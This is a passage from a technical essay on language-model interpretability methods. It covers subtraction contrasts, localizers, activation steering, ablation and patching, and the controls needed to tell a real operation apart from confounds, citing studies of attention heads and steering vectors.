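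The graded design thus removes only the assumption that the baseline lacks the operation. It still assumes that the prompts require the operation in the intended amounts, that nothing else changes along with those amounts, and that adding more of the operation leaves the rest of the processing unchanged. It also reveals only the part of the operation that varies. If the model checks every column for a carry, that checking is the same in all the sums and does not appear in the trend.

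### Whether to build the localizer into the experiment

Brain researchers disagreed in 2006 about whether to select a region with a separate localizer session or within the main experiment. Saxe and colleagues defended the separate session, in which researchers scan each person on a standard contrast, such as faces against objects, and select the region that responds. They then average that region's activity in the main experiment. Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, argued for making the localizing contrast one factor of a factorial design and using that contrast to decide where to look for the effects of the other factors.

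One objection to using a separate localizer is that it assumes a region's selectivity doesn't depend on context. If people see faces during a memory task in the localizer but do a different task in the main experiment, researchers can't separate the response to faces from its interaction with the task. A factorial design measures both.

Saxe and colleagues replied that using the same data to select a region and to measure it biases the result. This is correct for the localizing effect itself. Among thousands of units with no real effect, some will differ between conditions by chance, and they will seem selective if a researcher measures them again on the same prompts. But Friston and Henson propose testing the other main effect and the interaction. Using the notation for the two-by-two design, with the localizing factor as x, the researcher selects units by

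(h₁₀ + h₁₁) − (h₀₀ + h₀₁)

and then tests

h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀

If the four means are independent and equally noisy, chance errors in the first quantity are uncorrelated with those in the second, so the selection doesn't favour an interaction in either direction. If one condition is noisier than the others, the errors can be correlated. Researchers should check whether the conditions are equally noisy, because activations may vary more across some kinds of prompt than others.

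The two sides also disagreed about statistical power. Saxe and colleagues said that testing a few selected regions avoids a heavy correction for multiple comparisons. Friston and Henson answered that any analysis can restrict its search to a small area. Saxe and colleagues also warned that a factorial design uses scanning time on conditions of little interest, leaving fewer observations for the important ones. Friston and Henson replied that pooling all the data gives a better estimate of the noise.

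Scanning time is hardly a concern with a language model, because running four conditions takes little more time than running two. The loss of efficiency that Friston and Henson saw in splitting the data matters little too. A researcher can use a factorial design, select units on half of the prompts, and measure every effect, including the localizing one, on the other half. Most of the extra work is writing matched prompts for all four conditions.

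Friston and Henson expected separate localizers to disappear from brain imaging. Nearly twenty years later, AlKhamissi et al. and Jamaa et al. applied them to language models. They selected units with one set of texts and tested them on benchmarks in other formats. When removing the selected units has little effect, the localizer may have chosen the wrong units, or the model may use different units when the format changes. Crossing the contrast between beliefs and photographs with two or more question formats would show how much the selection depends on the format.

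## Whether intervening on the difference confirms the operation

Intervening on a model can show that an activation influences the output, which comparing activations can't show by itself. It doesn't show that the contrast isolates a single operation, because a confound can also influence the output. Researchers still often answer doubts about a contrast by intervening, and they take the contrast to be sound if changing the activations changes the behaviour as predicted.

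### Steering, ablation and patching

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, apply three common interventions to attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each move information between tokens. For a head with output z, the interventions are:

- Steering: z ← z + α·v, where v is the head's difference vector and α sets the strength
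- Ablation: z ← 0
- Patching: z ← the value of z on another prompt

Steering tests whether pushing the activation along v is enough to change the behaviour. Ablation tests whether removing the component impairs the behaviour. Patching tests whether the difference between two prompts' activations at one place in the model is enough to move one prompt's answer towards the other's.

Patching can look like independent evidence for a difference vector, but for a single pair of prompts it is the same thing as steering at full strength:

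h(b) + (h(t) − h(b)) = h(t)

Copying the target's activation into the baseline run adds the pair's whole difference vector, including any confounds.

### Steering with a confounded vector

For a small change v in the activation, the change in an output score is approximately g·v, where the gradient g gives the score's sensitivity to each unit. If v is the sum of the operation's contribution u and an unwanted part e, then

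g·v = g·u + g·e

A steering experiment measures only the combined effect of u and e on the score. In the earlier example with two units, u was (3, 0) and the confound e was (0, 2). If the score is the sum of the two units, steering raises it by 5, of which the confound contributes 2. If the score equals the second unit alone, steering still succeeds, but the whole increase of 2 comes from the confound.

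One of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' tasks shows how a vector could pass a test without isolating the intended operation. To make models less sycophantic, they contrast two requests for feedback on a haiku, one from a user who loves the poem and one from a user who hates it. Another model then judges whether the steered response points out more flaws or suggests more improvements. A vector could pass this test by making the model respond as if the user hated the poem. The model would then be as sycophantic as before, but towards a different opinion. The researchers name the user's opinion as the variable that produces the effect. The test is adequate if the goal is harsher criticism, but it doesn't show that the vector isolates a tendency to flatter.

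A difference vector can also encode the answer. Adding the difference in activations between "37 + 45 =" and "32 + 45 =" to a run on the second prompt could change the answer from 77 to 82 even if the vector encoded only a preference for 82 over 77. In late layers, where the model has nearly finished computing the answer, this is the most likely explanation.

Steering is also weak evidence about where an operation happens. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose heads by patching, then added each head's difference vector to its output. In Qwen-14B, averaged over the twelve fractions of heads they tried, this reduced sycophancy in 78% of cases, but steering randomly chosen heads with their own difference vectors did so in 64%. The choice of heads mattered more for inducing refusals, which worked in 46% of cases with the heads chosen by patching and 25% with random ones. These averages somewhat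 understate the benefit of choosing well, because one of the fractions was 100%, where every method steers the same heads.

### How reliably steering works

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested two methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods try to capture a task, such as giving a word's opposite, from prompts that contain worked examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which researchers add to the residual stream. A task vector is a residual-stream activation that replaces the one in a new prompt. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which a vector recovered a given fraction of the model's five-example accuracy when the prompt contained no examples.

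| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

These figures show that a method's success in one model doesn't reliably predict its success in another. They don't measure how often difference vectors work, because neither method subtracts a matched baseline. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' newer results for difference vectors also vary. When they chose heads by patching, average success in Qwen-14B ranged from 0.28 for turning prose into verse to 0.78 for reducing sycophancy. For refusals in OLMo-13B, success was 0.55 with patching and 0.58 when they chose heads with probes.

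A failure to steer doesn't refute a contrast, because the researcher may have used the wrong layer or strength. Success after a long search is weaker evidence than it looks. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight different numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model, and took the best score on 50 test words. This was sensible because it gave the method many chances to work before they called it unreliable. But to confirm a difference vector, a researcher would need to measure success on prompts that weren't used to choose the setting.

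Steering can also change behaviour the researcher didn't mean to affect. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for such side effects, tests interventions on prompts similar to those they are meant to correct and on a general knowledge exam. An intervention that changes everything a little can pass a test that measures only the intended behaviour.

### The second prompt decides what patching can find

Patching depends on a contrast because the researcher has to choose a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country. If a component has the same activation in both runs, patching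 it has no effect, however much the model depends on it.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, likewise describes patching as a test for the information that distinguishes two behaviours. Patching, like subtraction, therefore cannot reveal a step that both prompts share.

Choosing the second prompt can also help researchers narrow down what a component does. If zeroing a component damages the model's completion of "The Colosseum is in", the component may represent the landmark, the language or the fact that the sentence states a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation changes the language. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer patching to ablation in most situations, as long as researchers keep track of what each pair of prompts can reveal.

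Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that the choice of second prompt can determine whether patching finds the relevant attention heads. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Researchers had already identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda made the second prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", patching single heads missed most of the name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They suggest that changing the later name traces which name the model should give, or its position, while changing the opening names traces where the model processes the names themselves.

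Some researchers create the second prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for key words instead of substituting other words. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise made the peak effect of patching the MLPs two to five times as high as substitution did. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. In the sentences about John and Mary, the name movers normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name, but with noise they split it between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda recommend using real words where possible, though they tested only models with up to 6 billion parameters.

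### A counting model with two sources of information

Closer matching can hide part of what a model does. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. The model was right on 99.5% of new inputs.

The researchers found that the letter after the bar attends to its earlier occurrences and collects the count, which the colon then copies. They tested this by patching in activations from an input with one character before the bar changed to alter the count. Patching the attention output at either the letter or the colon accounted for the whole effect on the answer, and patching both added almost nothing more. One would expect this if the colon gets the count only from the letter.

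They then patched from randomly chosen inputs with a different count, so the letters and length could differ too. Other sources of information now affected the answer, including the positions of the last tokens and a rough count at the colon. Position is informative because longer inputs tend to have higher counts. Each input contains three different letters, each occurring one to nine times. If the counts are independent, the correlation between one letter's count and the total length is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

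The one-character changes couldn't reveal that the model uses position because they left the length unchanged. They isolated the precise counting, but a researcher who took that to be everything the model does would have been wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow differences to find out what a component tracks, and a wide range of prompts to confirm an explanation of the whole behaviour.

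### Dormant pathways

A further problem is that patching only one direction in an activation, instead of the whole vector, can change the output through a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the behaviour under study (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) cites this result as a case where a successful intervention did not find the real mechanism.

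An example with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose unit 1 is 1 when a sum carries and −1 when it doesn't, but no later component uses it. Unit 2 is always 0 for these prompts, but raising it would change the answer. Patching the whole activation from a carrying run into a non-carrying one replaces (−1, 0) with (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer.

Suppose we now patch only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The carrying activation has a component of 1/√2 along this direction and the non-carrying activation has −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, which is (1, 1). The patched activation is (0, 1). This raises unit 2 and changes the answer, although the model does not normally use unit 1's information about carrying.

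The difference vector in this example is (2, 0), and adding it has no effect on the answer, so simple subtraction avoids the error. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, because a search can find combinations like this diagonal. It is a warning sign if patching along one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

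In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitively sound explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. The example with two units shows only that the problem can occur, and the two sides disagree about how often it does and how to recognise it.

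### Compensation after ablation

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. When researchers remove a name mover head from GPT-2 small, backup heads that don't normally copy the name start to do so. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which other components compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 1 to the right answer's score lowers the score by only 0.3, the same as removing a head that adds 0.3 and has no backup. Compensation might explain some of the small losses after researchers ablate the units that a contrast localizer selects.

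Patching can miss components for a similar reason, depending on which prompt supplies the activation. Suppose component C is active on the target prompt but not on the baseline, and depends on two earlier components, A and B, whose activations also differ between the prompts. The table shows what happens to C when a researcher patches only A.

| Patch | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
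|---|---|---|
| A from the target into the baseline run | No effect | C becomes active |
| A from the baseline into the target run | C becomes inactive | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda use this example to argue that the two directions of patching test different things. Copying activations from the target prompt shows which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying them from the baseline shows which are necessary to maintain it. When C needs both A and B, patching A alone, B alone, both and neither would reveal the interaction, as in a factorial design.

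### Four kinds of evidence about attention heads

Quirke asked whether a head that passes the usual tests also carries a computation that works in another prompt. He studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. He distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

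- Necessity: zeroing the head damages one kind of task more than the others.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation.
- Repair: after zeroing the head, restoring its original activation in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer: moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation redirects the answer towards the original computation.

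Most heads did well on the first three. Quirke examined 18 combinations of model and task, including factual questions as a sixth kind of task. In 13 of them, he found five heads with clearly selective damage. Classifiers identified the kind of task from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy. He ran the full transfer test, with its controls, on about 8 of the 15 combinations that didn't involve factual questions.

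The clearest case is clock arithmetic in Qwen, such as working out what time it is a few hours before or after a given time. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486 nats. When Quirke zeroed only the leading head, restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%.

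He then moved that head's activation from a question about adding time into one about subtracting it. The log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.209, making it more than three times as likely. But the head was evidently carrying something broader than addition from the source prompt, because the corresponding rise was 1.338 when the source question asked for the same computation as the target. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including some in an impossible format.

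Other heads that seemed important while the model read the prompt had almost no effect after transfer, or the wrong one:

| Model and task | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Quirke also tested a difference vector in Qwen, using the mean residual-stream difference between problems of the form (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A classifier could easily tell the two operations apart, but adding the vector while the model wrote its answer produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts in either direction. With 32 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends up to 10.9%. Problems of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result.

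### What the failed transfers can show

A negative result means little if the method couldn't have detected a transfer. Quirke therefore ran two positive controls. In Qwen, adding a function vector for a comparison task to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised success from 0.267 to 0.800. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector never succeeded. The method can supply missing information about a task, but most of the transfer tests required it to override an instruction, and this control doesn't show that it can.

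For the second control, he trained three small transformers to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. One stored the choice of operation in a compact residual-stream state. Adding the difference vector there raised the rate at which the model switched operations from 0.04 to 0.94. The other two didn't form a strong state, so they couldn't be used to test the method. This result shows that a difference vector can override an instruction in principle, but it involved the residual stream of a tiny network, not an attention head in a large model.

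Quirke accepts that his results don't prove that portable computations are absent. He did not test larger models, MLPs or combinations of components thoroughly, and each kind of task had only 25 prompts with fixed wording. The earlier transfer experiments also lack complete confidence intervals. For the problems with multiplication, the added vector had almost no effect in one direction, which weakens that half of the result. An attempt to repeat the test in Llama failed its validity checks before he added any vector.

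A more basic reason not to treat transfer as the decisive test of an operation is that an activation holds only the operation's results. A head that adds one time to another might transfer a result, such as 7 o'clock, without transferring addition. The test is better suited to finding a signal that specifies which operation later components perform. Quirke's results are strong evidence against inferring such a signal from necessity, decodability and repair, but weaker evidence about which heads perform the calculation.

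### Controls for an operation, an answer and a disturbance

Quirke's controls compare the main intervention with others that keep the operation, the answer or the size of the change the same. The patches below could serve as the first two controls for carrying. Each row gives the expected answer if the patch moves only a carry signal, only an estimate of the sum's size, or the whole answer. In the size-estimate case, the model combines the estimate with the last digit, which it has already worked out.

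| Activation from | Patched into | Carry signal | Size estimate | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 + 36 = 64, carries | 32 + 45 = 77, no carry | 87 | 67 | 64 |
| 28 + 36 = 64, carries | 37 + 45 = 82, carries | 82 | 62 | 64 |
| 21 + 43 = 64, no carry | 32 + 45 = 77, no carry | 77 | 67 | 64 |

The top row is the main test. The middle row is the same-operation control, in which both sums carry, so moving only a carry signal should change nothing. If the answer moves towards 64 as strongly as in the main test, the patch is transferring something other than the need to carry, as in Quirke's clock questions.

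The bottom row is the same-answer control. Its source prompt has the same answer as the source in the main test but involves no carry. If both sources raise the score of 64 equally, the rise is due to the answer, not the operation. This control matters most late in the model. It also revealed a problem with Quirke's closest result to a positive one, a set of directions in one Qwen head that responded to several kinds of ordering. Adding these directions raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.222, but prompts with the same answer could produce a similar change. On ten prompts where the model was nearly tied between answers, the intervention never changed the top answer. Quirke therefore counts a transfer only if it changes which answer the model ranks first.

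The remaining control adds a random vector of the same length as the difference vector, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. In the small transformer where the intervention switched the operation 94% of the time, the strongest random vector switched it 33% of the time. Without this comparison, a researcher could mistake a 30% success rate for evidence of a meaningful direction.

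A random vector can be too weak a control for these interventions. In a space of 4,096 units, its cosine with any particular direction is typically only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so it has only a small component along any given direction that the model uses. The difference in activations between two unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length, is a stricter control because it contains the kinds of variation that real text produces.

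Even an intervention that passes all these controls could work because of a confound that accompanies every carry. Suppose the activation from 28 + 36 encodes only that the ones digits are large. If later layers use that information to compute a carry, the answer in the main test will change to 87, just as it would if the patch had moved a carry signal.
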